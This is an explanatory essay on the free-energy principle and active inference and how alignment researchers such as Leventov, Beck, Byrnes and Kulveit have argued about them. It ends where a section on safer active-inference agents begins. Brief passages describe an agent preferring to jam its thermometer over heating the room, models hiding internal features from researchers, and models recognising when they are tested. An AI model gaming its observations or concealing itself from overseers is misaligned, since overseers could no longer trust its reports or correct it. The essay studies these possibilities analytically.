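# How alignment and machine-learning researchers have received the free-energy principle

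## What the free-energy principle and active inference say

The free-energy principle is a mathematical description of things that persist, such as cells, brains and organisms. Its most ambitious versions cover anything that has a boundary. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, put forward the first version in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain. According to the principle, any system that keeps its form over time behaves as if it were minimising variational free energy, an upper bound on how surprising its observations are. Active inference is the theory of action that developed alongside it. An agent built on this theory predicts what it would observe under each course of action, and favours actions that it expects to produce the observations it prefers and to give it new information.

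The ideas have spread well beyond neuroscience. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) lists psychiatry, robotics, physics and economics among the fields they have inspired. A small number of researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued about them, sometimes heatedly.

Some of that argument comes from confusing three claims, any one of which a person can accept while doubting the other two. Predictive processing is a hypothesis about the brain, and experiments can count against it. The free-energy principle is a piece of mathematics about systems that persist, and if it applies at all, it applies to a bacterium as much as to a person. Active inference is a theory of how agents choose actions, and it requires beliefs about the future and a rule for acting on them, both of which predictive processing lacks.

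### Predictive processing

In predictive processing, the brain constantly runs a model of the world, uses it to predict the next input, and passes to higher levels of processing mainly the difference between the prediction and what arrived. On an older picture of perception, the brain instead turns signals from the eye, stage by stage, into something abstract, such as "a cup". Friston and his collaborator Thomas Parr trace the predictive idea to the nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who held that perception is unconscious inference. *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) tells the whole history as a return to Helmholtz's view.

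Predictive coding is the best-known detailed version. It describes the cortex as a hierarchy in which higher levels hold abstract, slowly changing guesses and lower levels register detail. Predictions flow down, and errors travel up and revise the guesses. In this account, the brain also estimates how much to trust each signal, and *Predictive coding in psychopathology* counts this "precision weighting" among the framework's central concepts. Someone driving in fog, for example, should rely more on memory of the road than on what they can see.

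There is decent evidence that the brain predicts its sensory input. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) collects studies in which researchers found neurons in visual and auditory cortex that encode predictions or prediction errors. In one study of face-selective areas, images that set off a large early response in higher areas then produced less activity in lower ones, as expected if predictions from the higher areas were cancelling the input. Jan Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group and is more sympathetic to these ideas than most alignment researchers. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he told the interviewer Daniel Filan that neuroscientists now find the claim about predicting sensory input fairly uncontroversial but are divided over the claim about action.

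The evidence for predictive coding supports the free-energy principle less than one might think. In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, Gershman (2019) shows that predictive coding follows from the principle only if one also assumes a hierarchical model, Gaussian beliefs that treat each variable separately, a quadratic approximation to the free energy, and minimisation by gradient descent. Finding error neurons therefore supports the principle and these assumptions only in combination, and if neuroscientists had found none, a defender of the principle could have substituted another algorithm.

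### The generative model and variational free energy

The shared mathematics starts with a generative model, a probability model of how hidden states of the world produce observations. Its prior, p(s), is the probability of each hidden state s before any observation. Its likelihood, p(o|s), is the probability of an observation o if the state is s. Their product is the joint probability, p(o,s).

Take a room that is either warm or cold, with equal prior odds, and a thermometer that reads "warm" or "cold" and is right 90% of the time. The thermometer reads "warm". Bayes' rule gives the new belief, or posterior:

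p(warm | "warm") = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The denominator here is p(o), the overall probability of the reading, and to get it one has to add up over every hidden state. A room with two states makes that trivial. A visual scene, with its countless combinations of objects, positions and lighting, makes it hopeless. So instead of computing the posterior one can propose some belief q(s), give it a score, and improve it. Variational free energy is the score:

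F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

E_q means an average over the states, weighted by how probable q makes them. Everything inside the brackets is easy to compute, since p(o,s) is only prior times likelihood. To see why a low score is good, write p(o,s) as p(s|o) × p(o) and split the logarithm:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)] − ln p(o) = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise of the observation, a technical term for how improbable the observation is under the model. It applies to a thermostat as well as to a person. Because the divergence is never negative, F is never less than the surprise. The surprise does not depend on q, so any change of belief that lowers F must bring q closer to the true posterior, even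 though nobody has computed that posterior.

In the example, the surprise of a "warm" reading is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the agent ignores the thermometer and stays at 50/50, F is about 1.20, and the extra 0.51 is the divergence between its belief and the correct one. If the agent moves to 90/10, the divergence is zero and F falls to 0.69. Complete certainty is also a mistake, because it raises F to about 0.80.

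F also equals the distance the belief has moved from the prior (its "complexity") plus how badly the belief accounts for the reading. Staying at 50/50 gives a complexity of 0 and a misfit of 1.20. Moving to 90/10 raises the complexity to 0.37 but lowers the misfit to 0.33, so F falls from 1.20 to 0.70. F is therefore lower when a belief explains the data better, and higher when it moves further from what the agent already thought.

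Machine-learning researchers also use Friston's free energy, F, but with its sign reversed, and call it the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Maximising the ELBO is the same computation as minimising F. Eli Sennesh, a researcher who had spent years on this literature, made this point in a comment on Alexander (2018), *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy*. He also described active inference as ordinary variational inference with bodily position and motor commands added to the variables.

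Gershman points out that if the agent may choose any q, minimising F gives exactly the Bayesian posterior, so the free-energy account of perception predicts the same behaviour as the older hypothesis that the brain does Bayesian inference. The predictions differ only when something restricts q. A common restriction treats each variable as independent of the others, so an agent would form separate beliefs about a stranger's height and weight and ignore that tall people weigh more. This produces systematic errors that psychologists can look for when testing the theory.

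### From the brain to anything with a boundary

So far F is a tool for updating beliefs, but the free-energy principle makes the much larger claim that anything that persists already behaves as though it were using this tool. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, describe the principle as reversing biologists' familiar question of what things must do in order to exist, because it starts from the fact that things exist and works out what they must therefore do.

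The argument goes roughly as follows. Describe the world as a set of states x that change under a regular flow plus random noise:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Suppose that the system settles into a pattern in which some states stay typical of it. A human body, for example, spends nearly all its time near 37 degrees. Physicists call this pattern a steady-state density. For a living thing it is a nonequilibrium one, because the organism has to keep consuming energy to stay there. One can then split the flow into a part that circulates among equally probable states and a part that moves towards more probable ones, which lowers surprise. Noise pushes the system away from its typical states, and the second part of the flow brings it back.

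The free-energy principle describes the boundary between a system and its surroundings as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the system's inside statistically independent of its outside. Friston and colleagues illustrate this with a single cell. The blanket consists of "sensory" states, supplied by the surface of the membrane, and "active" states, supplied by the actin filaments beneath it. The chemistry inside the cell and the fluid around it affect each other only through the blanket, so someone who knew the blanket's exact state would learn nothing more about the inside by looking outside.

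The philosophical claims depend on the last step, which interprets internal states as beliefs. For any given state of the blanket, there is a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over what lies outside, so one can pair the two and read the internal state as if it encoded a belief q about the outside world. Under this pairing, the internal and active states follow the gradient of the free energy of that belief. The cell then looks as though it is inferring what surrounds it and acting to stay a cell. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) also describes a system failing to sustain itself. A fish out of water occupies states that are not characteristic of fish, and if that continues it will soon cease to exist.

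The free-energy principle claims only that a system behaves "as if" it held beliefs, and this claim rests on assumptions. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, note that the theory takes the steady state as an axiom and doesn't explain whether a particular system has one or how it gets there. Their physical examples include convection cells in a heated fluid, which few people would say have beliefs. They also report ongoing disputes over the technical conditions, including a detailed critique by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai in 2020. Friston and colleagues note that the straightforward form of the argument needs more internal states than sensory ones, so it covers only fairly large things with rich internal dynamics. Millidge and colleagues also describe how the theory has changed. A first phase, from 2006, offered intuitive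 arguments about brains resisting disorder. A second, from about 2013, recast them in the physics of random systems and led to Friston's monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019).

Friston and colleagues compare the free-energy principle to Hamilton's principle of least action in mechanics, which describes how a ball flies but not how to throw one. They say that the principle, as mathematics, cannot be falsified. To get a theory that an experiment could refute, someone has to choose a specific generative model for a specific creature. Sennesh similarly said that the principle is more like "supervised learning" than like any particular trained network. Friston and colleagues readily call the principle "(almost) tautological", and critics have since used the same point against them.

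Any success or failure of the free-energy principle needs careful interpretation. Gershman concludes that the principle has no fixed set of distinctive claims, and that its claims vary with the assumptions. He does not think this is fatal, provided that people state the assumptions and check them.

### Active inference: preferences and a rule for choosing

In the room example, the agent reduced F to 0.69 after the "warm" reading. It could go no lower, because 0.69 was the surprise of the reading itself, which the agent could not reduce by changing its beliefs. To get less surprising readings in future, the agent has to act.

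Active inference is the claim that the same equations describe both revising a prediction to fit the world and acting to make the prediction true. Kulveit explained this to Filan using the example of a cup of tea. Suppose I predict that I will be holding the cup in a few seconds, but I am not holding it now. I can remove the error by revising the prediction or by picking up the cup.

For planning, though, F is the wrong quantity, since it scores a belief against an observation that has already arrived. A planner needs a score for observations that have not happened yet. Active inference supplies expected free energy, G, and computes it for each possible course of action. The literature calls a course of action a "policy", which is confusing, because in reinforcement learning that word means a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In the form that van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024),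 in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, set out,

G = KL[q(o) || p(o|C)] + E_q(s)[H(p(o|s))]

Here q(o) and q(s) are the agent's predictions about observations and states if it follows the policy. The preference distribution p(o|C) encodes the agent's goals as probabilities of future observations, and the C only marks it as a statement of preference. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep this distribution strictly separate from the generative model, a useful distinction that much of the older literature does not make.

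The left-hand term, risk, measures how far the observations the agent expects depart from the ones it prefers. The right-hand term, ambiguity, measures how noisy the observations would still be if the agent knew the true state. The H in it stands for entropy, the uncertainty in a distribution. A policy that leads to a place with a flickering thermometer scores worse on this term than one that leads to a place with a reliable thermometer. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) says this split also explains the name "expected free energy", since risk is a relative entropy and ambiguity is an expected energy.

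Now the agent has a heater and prefers 90% of its readings to be "warm". The room becomes warm with probability 0.9 if the heater is on and 0.1 if it is off. The thermometer is still wrong one time in ten, so turning the heater on leads to a "warm" reading with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and leaving it off leads to one with probability 0.18.

| | Chance of a "warm" reading | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
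|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Heater off | 0.18 | 1.44 | 0.33 | 1.76 |

(The entries are rounded separately.) The agent then picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−G). That gives about an 80% chance of turning the heater on and a 20% chance of staying cold. If the agent has a stronger preference and wants "warm" readings 99% of the time, the chance of turning the heater on rises to about 95%.

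G also has a second form, equal to the first, which brings out what advocates like best about it:

G = −(expected information gain) − E_q(o)[ln p(o|C)]

The information gain, or epistemic value, is how much the agent expects its beliefs about hidden states to change once it sees what happens. The other term is the average log-preference for the outcomes. In the heater case, both actions have the same information gain, about 0.15, so the choice depends only on the preference term.

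Van Oostrum and colleagues work through an example in which information matters. An agent starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds a reward and the other a loss, but the agent does not know which is which, and it cannot leave an arm once it enters. A fourth location holds a cue that shows where the reward is. The preference distribution contains nothing about cues, yet when the agent plans two moves ahead, its most likely first move is to the cue, with a probability of about 30%, compared with 27% for each arm and 15% for staying put. Once it has read the cue, the information term drops to zero, and its most likely next move is to the arm with the reward.

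At the start, the most likely single plan is to go to the cue and stay there, because the usual approximation scores each time step separately and so counts the cue's information twice. This does no harm in this maze, since the agent plans again after every move.

The oddest part of the theory is that it treats goals as probabilities. Gershman objects that a person born into poverty may find it highly probable that he will lack basic goods, yet he does not want to lack them. The usual reply is that ancestors who spent much time in bad states left fewer descendants, so creatures evolved to treat those states as improbable. Kulveit described this mechanism to Filan as a "fixed prior", meaning one that experience cannot revise, though he disliked the term. His example is body temperature. When a person gets cold, the brain cannot learn to expect a lower temperature, so the prediction error persists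 and the person puts on a sweater. He said that without something like a fixed prior, an active-inference system would explore a little and then make its surroundings as predictable as it could.

The agent's choice also depends on whether its preferences are about readings, as in the formula above, or about hidden states. Suppose the agent could jam the thermometer so that it always reads "warm". Ambiguity would fall to zero and risk would be about 0.11, so G would be about 0.11. That is lower than the 0.35 for heating the room, so the agent would prefer to jam the thermometer. Filan raised a similar puzzle in the interview when he asked why someone who predicts that they will see a cup wouldn't just look at a picture of one. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) includes a version of G with risk over states, along with a further term that rewards learning how states produce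 observations. With preferences over states, if the agent prefers a warm room 90% of the time, heating scores about 0.33, while jamming the thermometer and leaving the heater off scores 1.76, so the agent would prefer to heat the room. To predict what an agent that minimises expected free energy will do, we therefore need to know which version of G it uses and what its preferences are.

Anyone who knows reinforcement learning will find much of this familiar. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward, usually the sum

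R = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where u is the reward at each step and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. If each "warm" reading earned one point, a reinforcement learner would compare 0.82 with 0.18 and would also learn to switch the heater on. The visible differences are that active inference states goals as a distribution and has curiosity in the objective from the start. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) presents this as an advantage, because it removes the need to bolt an exploration bonus onto the reward. Gershman answers that an ordinary reward-maximiser which plans several steps ahead will also seek information, since information pays off later. Whether the two approaches differ in any way that counts is a dispute of its own.

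*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* describes active inference as a refinement of the free-energy principle, and Friston and colleagues treat it as a consequence of the principle, but a researcher can adopt either without the other. An engineer can write down a generative model and a preference distribution, compute G, and build a working agent without holding any view about cells or steady states. A physicist could accept the argument about Markov blankets and still think that G is a poor way to choose actions. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* also separates the two, treating the principle as a mathematical construct for which falsifiability is not a clear aim, and active inference as a theory of brain processes that experiments can test, though it reports that some researchers doubt whether the theory's predictions differ enough from those of rival theories.

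### Who has engaged with the theory

Few people in and around AI alignment have engaged with the free-energy principle and active inference, and those who have fall into a few camps. Kulveit is the clearest advocate among alignment researchers. He thinks the field would have better odds with something like a physics of intelligent systems, and he likens active inference to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, messy because it is unfinished, though he suspects that the ambition to explain everything may overreach. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AGI (possible general AI that uses learning algorithms similar to the human brain's), studies the brain as Friston does but rejects the principle. Others are former insiders, above all Beren Millidge, first author on the *Walkthrough*, who spent his doctorate on active inference and came away doubting that it offers much in practice beyond reinforcement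 learning. Most machine-learning researchers have said very little either way. They routinely use the evidence lower bound but seem to feel no need for the rest of the theory.

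## The case for active inference as a general theory of agency

The alignment researchers who defend active inference mostly defend it as an account of what an agent is, and care less about whether it is the best way to build one. Roman Leventov, a researcher with the Gaia Consortium, made the fullest case in essays he posted in 2022 and 2023. In *The two conceptions of Active Inference* (2022), he blames much of the confusion about active inference on people using the name for both an architecture and a theory of agency. An engineer could build the architecture and compare it with a reinforcement learner on some task. The theory describes what any agent does, whatever its design. Leventov points out that if someone grades architectures by how well they fit the theory, none can score higher than active inference, because the architecture and the theory share the same mathematics. A case for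 the theory therefore has to rest on something other than that comparison.

### A vocabulary for unknown machines

Leventov's main reason for favouring active inference is that nobody knows what the first human-level AI will look like. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), he lists several candidates, including a reinforcement learner, a transformer that outputs decisions, Yann LeCun's proposed design, and a swarm of smaller systems. The machine might also redesign itself later. An alignment plan that refers to "the reward function" is of little use if the machine has none. Leventov wants terms for goals, beliefs and agency that apply to all of these designs, and he looks for them in physics because every machine is subject to its laws.

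This argument supports having a general theory of agency more than it supports choosing active inference. Leventov names thermodynamic machine learning and the principle of maximal coding rate reduction as rivals that also start from physics, but he does not show that active inference is better than either.

In *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* (2022), he treats the free-energy principle as the default theory of any agent, but allows that a more specific theory may predict better in some cases. The agent may live in a world with its own rules, such as a chess game, its design may be too rigid for it to adapt, or a larger system around it may force it to behave in a certain way. He concedes that rigidity is extremely common in AI, since AI agents can almost never change their own source code. One therefore has to check how far the default theory misleads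 about current systems before relying on it.

In active inference, a goal is a belief about the future. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) describes an agent that supposes it has reached its goal and asks what it most probably did to get there, rather than asking what it must do to reach the goal. An agent that wants to be in Prague on Friday would assume that it is there on Friday and infer that it must have bought a train ticket.

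Leventov goes further and holds that to have a goal is to believe that one is an agent pursuing that goal. He infers that if a neural network contains a feature (a pattern of activity that stands for a concept) representing the network itself, researchers could find the network's goals by checking which other features connect strongly to that one. He assumes that the network has not learned to hide features from them.

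In this theory, goals are beliefs in the sense that both have the same mathematical form, but an agent still has to keep them separate. The agent in the cold room has to expect cold readings while preferring warm ones. If it merged its goals and beliefs completely, it could not notice that anything was wrong.

Leventov also thinks that reward is a poor basic concept for alignment because it does not fit every agent. A language model trained only to predict text has no reward, yet he counts it as an agent. Kulveit made a milder version of the point to Filan, saying that someone who starts from reinforcement learning will find it harder to describe pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pre-training with a good deal of reinforcement learning, so reward does describe part of how a current model came about.

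Wen (2025) adds in *The Missing Reward* that even agents that learn from their own experience need people to design their rewards, and thinks the growing workforce this takes will hold back progress. But an active-inference agent needs a preference distribution, which somebody, or something like evolution, still has to supply. Leventov admits that the theory in its most general form leaves open where preferences come from.

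He even equates the general theory with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same means, such as survival. If he is right, the theory describes what a well-meaning AI and a dangerous one have in common, but alignment researchers also need to tell the two apart.

### Reinforcement learning as a limiting case

Leventov argues that active inference contains reinforcement learning as a limiting case, but not the reverse. He takes this from a 2022 paper by Barp and colleagues. In this limit, the agent's internal dynamics follow their most likely path exactly and its observations carry no random noise.

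The formula for G shows roughly why this works. Without noise, ambiguity is zero and only risk remains:

G = KL[q(o) || p(o|C)] = −H(q(o)) − E_q(o)[ln p(o|C)]

If the reward for an observation is the logarithm of its preferred probability, u(o) = ln p(o|C), then minimising G maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the outcomes. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a standard method, maximises expected reward plus a bonus for keeping actions varied. In a one-step problem where each action leads reliably to its own outcome, varied actions and varied outcomes are the same thing, so the two objectives match.

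In a version of the room example where the thermometer is never wrong and the heater always works, the agent prefers 90% of its readings to be "warm". Turning the heater on gives G = −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and leaving it off gives −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If the agent chooses with probabilities proportional to e^(−G), it turns the heater on 90% of the time. A maximum-entropy learner with rewards of −0.11 and −2.30 does the same. An ordinary reward-maximiser would turn it on every time, and so would the agent if its preference were so strong that the randomness disappeared.

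*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* contains a similar claim about expected utility theory and Bayesian experimental design. Removing the information gain from the second form of G leaves an agent that maximises expected utility, while removing the preferences leaves one that chooses the most informative experiment. However, any sum of two objectives contains each of them as a special case, so containment alone does not show that a theory is deeper than those it contains. One would also need a reason to think that this particular sum is the right one.

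Some advocates of active inference accept that it can also be described in terms of reinforcement learning. Jeff Beck, a computational neuroscientist who defends the free-energy principle, thinks one can translate either kind of agent into the other with the right reward function and method of inference, even when the agent sees only part of the world. Kulveit told Filan that one could read the equations of active inference as reinforcement learning with extra terms for tracking information, and that his preference for active inference might be partly aesthetic.

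### Why Leventov thinks the theory fails in the end

Leventov calls active inference "doomed" as a final theory of agency, in the same sense as Newtonian mechanics, which physicists have superseded but engineers still use. Active inference requires an agent to hold one coherent probability distribution over everything it has beliefs about. He objects that most real agents cannot combine their beliefs in this way, a problem he calls intrinsic contextuality.

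An agent's beliefs can depend on the context of a question in a way that no single distribution q can represent. Suppose a manager oversees three projects, and people only ask her about two at a time. She always says that one is on schedule and the other is late, and either is equally likely to be the late one. Her beliefs about any pair are coherent, but no joint distribution over all three projects can match them, because with only two possible verdicts, at least two of the three projects must share one.

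Leventov thinks the ultimate decision theory should be quantum, because the mathematics of quantum theory deals with quantities that have no joint distribution. In 2023 he knew of early work on extending the free-energy principle in this direction, but of no finished quantum version of active inference.

One could reply that a single coherent q is an idealisation, and that idealised agents are useful even if none exist. Leventov more or less accepts this, but it weakens his case, which rested on the theory's generality. By December 2023, in *Refinement of Active Inference agency ontology*, he no longer thought any framework of agency was foundational, and wanted to judge each by how much it helps engineers with problems such as control, interpretability and coordination. He also worried that active inference might be too constrained to model cooperation between a few people or institutions,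 and wondered whether LeCun's design was a better middle ground.

### Beck's definition of an agent

Beck made a different argument in the comments on Byrnes's 2023 post against the free-energy principle. He said that its proponents are trying to define what it means for matter to have beliefs, not really to design better agents. He compared this to mathematics before the late nineteenth century, when it seemed obvious that any property defines a set. Mathematicians found that this idea led to contradictions only when they tried to write it down formally. Beck thinks our everyday notion of a belief might contain a similar flaw, and that we will not find out until someone tries to formalise it.

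In Beck's view, reinforcement learning does not supply the definition of an agent. It describes what an agent can sense and do, how it forms beliefs, and what reward it tries to maximise, but not where the agent stops. Beck asked whether his brain ends at the base of his skull, at his fingertips, or with the things he has arranged on his desk. An observer also cannot work out the reward from behaviour, because an agent's choices depend on both its rewards and its beliefs.

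For example, suppose an agent's log-odds of turning on the heater equal the reward it gets from warmth times how much it thinks the heater raises the chance of warmth. One agent values warmth at 4 and thinks the heater raises the chance by 0.5. Another values warmth at 2 and thinks the heater raises the chance by 1. The product is 2 for both, so each turns the heater on about 88% of the time, and an observer couldn't tell them apart. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward from behaviour, needs extra assumptions to distinguish them. A common one is that the agent's beliefs are optimal, which Beck doesn't find credible.

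Beck would define an agent by the statistics of its boundary, p(o,a), the joint distribution of its observations and actions. The Markov blanket is supposed to determine where that boundary lies. Surprise replaces reward, so an agent is something that acts to stay close to the pattern that defines it. Beck admitted that the treatment of the boundary needs more work and that, for technical reasons, replacing reward with surprise does not quite succeed.

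He did not claim that this makes reinforcement learning redundant. Given a reward, one can find the pattern of behaviour that results from pursuing it, and given a pattern, one can, under assumptions, find a reward that would produce it. Which method to use depends on what one knows at the start:

| What one knows | What Beck would use |
|---|---|
| The reward and how the world works | Reinforcement learning |
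| The reward, but not how the world works | Reinforcement learning that also seeks information |
| How the world works and how the agent behaves, but not the reward | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Only how the agent behaves | The free-energy principle |

The heater example also shows a problem with Beck's definition. The two agents have identical boundary statistics, so by his definition they are the same agent. But if both became convinced that the heater always works, the one that values warmth at 4 would turn it on about 98% of the time, while the other would stay at 88%. Beck could answer that a long enough record would include occasions when the agents learned something about heaters, which would distinguish them. That seems right, but the record would then have to cover the conditions that matter, and nobody has yet observed many of the worrying conditions for advanced AI.

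Byrnes replied that he thinks of reinforcement learning as a family of algorithms and never took it to define agents. If he understands a robot's algorithm well enough, he can answer any question about what it will do, even if he has no idea whether to call it an agent or what it "believes". Even with people, it is hard to say whether someone believes a claim if they deny it but act as though it were true, however much we know about their brain. Conversely, a perfect definition of belief would not tell anyone how the brain works or how to build general AI. Byrnes also drew the opposite conclusion from the puzzle about where an agent ends. He suspects that the boundary is arbitrary and that there is nothing to define.

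Byrnes said he would be interested in a definition of agency, derived from the free-energy principle, that counts a person as an agent but not a rock or a flame. He would then try to restate the definition without the principle, and if he couldn't, he would have his first good reason to use the principle. He and Beck are partly asking different questions, since Beck wants to know what minds are and Byrnes wants to predict what a particular machine will do. Byrnes's question seems more urgent for making AI safe. But he assumes that we will understand the machine's algorithm, and so far nobody understands large neural networks that well.

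### Why a text predictor already acts

Kulveit applied the theory to large language models. In 2022 and 2023, many alignment researchers described these models as "simulators", a term from an essay by Janus. On that view, a model learns to imitate whatever produced its training text but does not itself act on the world. Kulveit told Filan that some people had begun to base safety ideas on this passivity, which he thought would not last. He explained why in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (April 2023), and *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) gave a more formal version of the argument.

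The argument begins with how a language model is trained. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the error. In predictive processing terms, this stage involves perception but no action, with the tokens as sensory input and the language model as a generative model of the world that the text describes.

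Once people use the model, its predictions start to have effects. People publish its text on web pages, carry out plans it wrote, connect it to software that acts on its output, and pick up ideas and phrases from it. All of this can change what people write later, and developers train later models on that writing, so there is a causal path from the model's output back to its input. Kulveit and colleagues treat the output as the "active" states of a Markov blanket and the training text as the "sensory" ones.

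In 2023 this path was slow and lost most of the information. Developers trained a new generation of a model about once a year, on old text, and most of what the previous model had done left no trace in that text. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once, but feedback on a language model's actions could take a year and reach a different model.

Filan objected that the loop is already closed while a model is running, because each token the model produces joins the text it reads before producing the next one. A commenter on *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* made the same objection, with the example of a model writing a history of tools while something outside keeps inserting unlikely words. The model will steer the text back towards a likely sequence, which looks a lot like acting to make a prediction true. Kulveit largely agreed with Filan, but compared this loop to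 a short-term memory that never gets stored. A model's deep assumptions about cause and effect come mostly from pre-training, when nothing it did had consequences.

To close the larger loop, what a model does after release must affect the training of its successors. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw this happening in three ways, each tighter than the one before:

1. Developers train a new model on web text that includes the old model's output.
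2. They fine-tune later versions on users' conversations with earlier ones.
3. They update the model continuously from its own output and users' replies.

Successive models must also be similar enough for a later one to recognise an earlier one's text as, in some sense, its own. Leventov had already proposed treating a lineage of models as one agent. At first he counted the developers' beliefs among the agent's internal states, but in *How evolutionary lineages of LLMs can plan their own future* he found it useful to separate the lineage from its developers.

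The analogy is weakest for goals. Filan asked what in a language model corresponds to the fixed priors that keep a person seeking warmth, and Kulveit agreed that pre-training does not supply any. He suggested that some of a model's beliefs are fixed in a similar way by later training, which teaches it what a helpful assistant would say. Filan replied that people can remove the safety training from a very large model for less than a hundred dollars, which would be surprising if that training had installed anything fundamental. Kulveit accepted that the training is much shallower than human drives, because those are present from birth and shape everything learned afterwards. Janus, commenting on Kulveit's post, expected that a model without such drives would still act to make the world more predictable once the loop closed, but probably in a very different direction from an animal or a human.

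### What Kulveit expected, and what has happened

Active inference implies that reducing prediction error is enough to learn a rich model of the world. If so, a system trained only on text should learn about more than text. Kulveit and colleagues cite evidence, already available in 2023, that language models form internal representations of the world, contrary to critics who expected them only to imitate word patterns. They also admit that the theory's prediction is obvious in hindsight. The simulator view implied it too, so its success gives no reason to prefer active inference.

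Kulveit expected developers to give models faster feedback, because customers would want models that adapt to new information and act on their own. This came true, and models now routinely search the web, run code, read error messages and try again. A model's output affects its environment through the software around it, and *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (July 2026) describes these effects as closing a control loop. But the forecast was based on what customers would pay for and didn't require a theory of agency. Bing Chat and Google's Bard could also already search the web in 2023.

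Most of this feedback reaches a model while it is running, but Kulveit's argument was mainly about training, where the picture is more mixed. Text written by models is now common on the web, so some of it almost certainly ends up in later training sets. Developers also deliberately train models on model-written text, and some companies train on their customers' conversations. Continuous updating, which would give the tightest feedback of the three routes, does not seem to be standard practice. The larger change is probably that developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools, so the results of a model's actions do alter the model. A score that somebody designed drives this learning, so the loop has largely closed through reward, the concept Leventov hoped to replace.

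Kulveit expected a closed loop to make models more self-aware, though he called this speculative. He told Filan to imagine being somewhere in a large building and seeing only the feeds from hundreds of security cameras. The quickest way to find out which person on the screens was you would be to wave. A system that acts and sees the results should likewise learn to pick itself out. Filan pointed out that you could also look for the person sitting in front of all the monitors, so action helps but may not be necessary.

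There is now some evidence that models know things about themselves. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* reports that recent frontier models can judge how confident they are in their knowledge and use that judgement in decisions, though how well they do depends on the type of question. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, argue that language models can learn facts about themselves by introspection. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, warns against trusting what models say about themselves, since they can assemble a convincing report from memorised text. Ackerman takes inspiration from behavioural studies instead.

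All this is consistent with Kulveit's prediction, but it does not test his explanation, which would require comparing models that differ only in how tight their feedback loop is. The clearest success is a smaller prediction he described to Filan, that models trained on web text would tend to guess that they are ChatGPT because so much of the text about AI systems concerns ChatGPT. By 2024 he thought this was happening. The prediction follows from the contents of the training data and does not depend on active inference.

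*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* describes evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, as a property that models from different companies converge on. It attributes this to later training, which encourages models to work out what users expect of them. In 2022, Leventov was very sceptical that chat models would learn to tell training from deployment unless developers marked the difference, because the conversations would look the same in both. Recognising a test is a slightly different skill, but its spread across models counts against his reasoning.

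He also proposed testing for curiosity by training a chat model on dialogues in which nobody asks for clarification, then giving it an ambiguous request. He would have counted a clarifying question as strong confirmation of the theory. Current chat models do ask such questions, but their training data contains many of them, so ordinary use does not meet his condition.

Kulveit also predicted, speculatively, that models' beliefs would increasingly "pull" the world towards them. He imagined a model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation and put it in papers and blogs, the next model trains on these, and training reinforces whatever computation produced the explanation. He stressed that this could happen without the model wanting anything.

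A simple calculation illustrates the effect. Let w be the share of web pages on the formula that use the explanation, and m the share of a model's answers that do. Suppose that in each round retraining moves the model half of the way towards the web, while readers move the web a tenth of the way towards the model:

m → m + 0.5(w − m)

w → w + 0.1(m − w)

If m starts at 60% and w at 20%, the two meet at about 27%. Without the readers' influence, the model would have fallen to 20%. This is ordinary feedback. As Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, machine-learning researchers already study cases of it as "performative prediction", meaning predictions that change what they predict. Some influence of this kind must exist, since people repeat what models tell them. It is still unknown how strong it is and whether training comes to favour computations because they change the world. Kulveit says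 that anyone who dislikes the language of active inference can instead think of a control loop between the model and the world.

The prediction that depends most on active inference is that closing the loop would by itself make models more like agents. Kulveit and colleagues expected minimising prediction error alone to produce a drive to change the world, without anyone trying to make the models agent-like. Models have become much more agent-like since 2023, but developers deliberately trained them to be, so the change does not show what minimising prediction error would have done alone. A fair test would compare two copies of a model that learns only by predicting text, one whose output influences the text it trains on next and one whose output does not. If only the first began to steer its future text towards what it could predict, that would be good evidence for Kulveit's view.

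## Proposals to build safer AI on active inference

Some researchers want to build agents on active inference because they expect such agents to be safer than reinforcement learners. They mostly argue that people could read the agent's beliefs, that its goals would take the form of a preference distribution instead of a reward, and that its curiosity would make it find out what people want before it acts. Almost all of this work is still theoretical.

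### A network of agents that share beliefs

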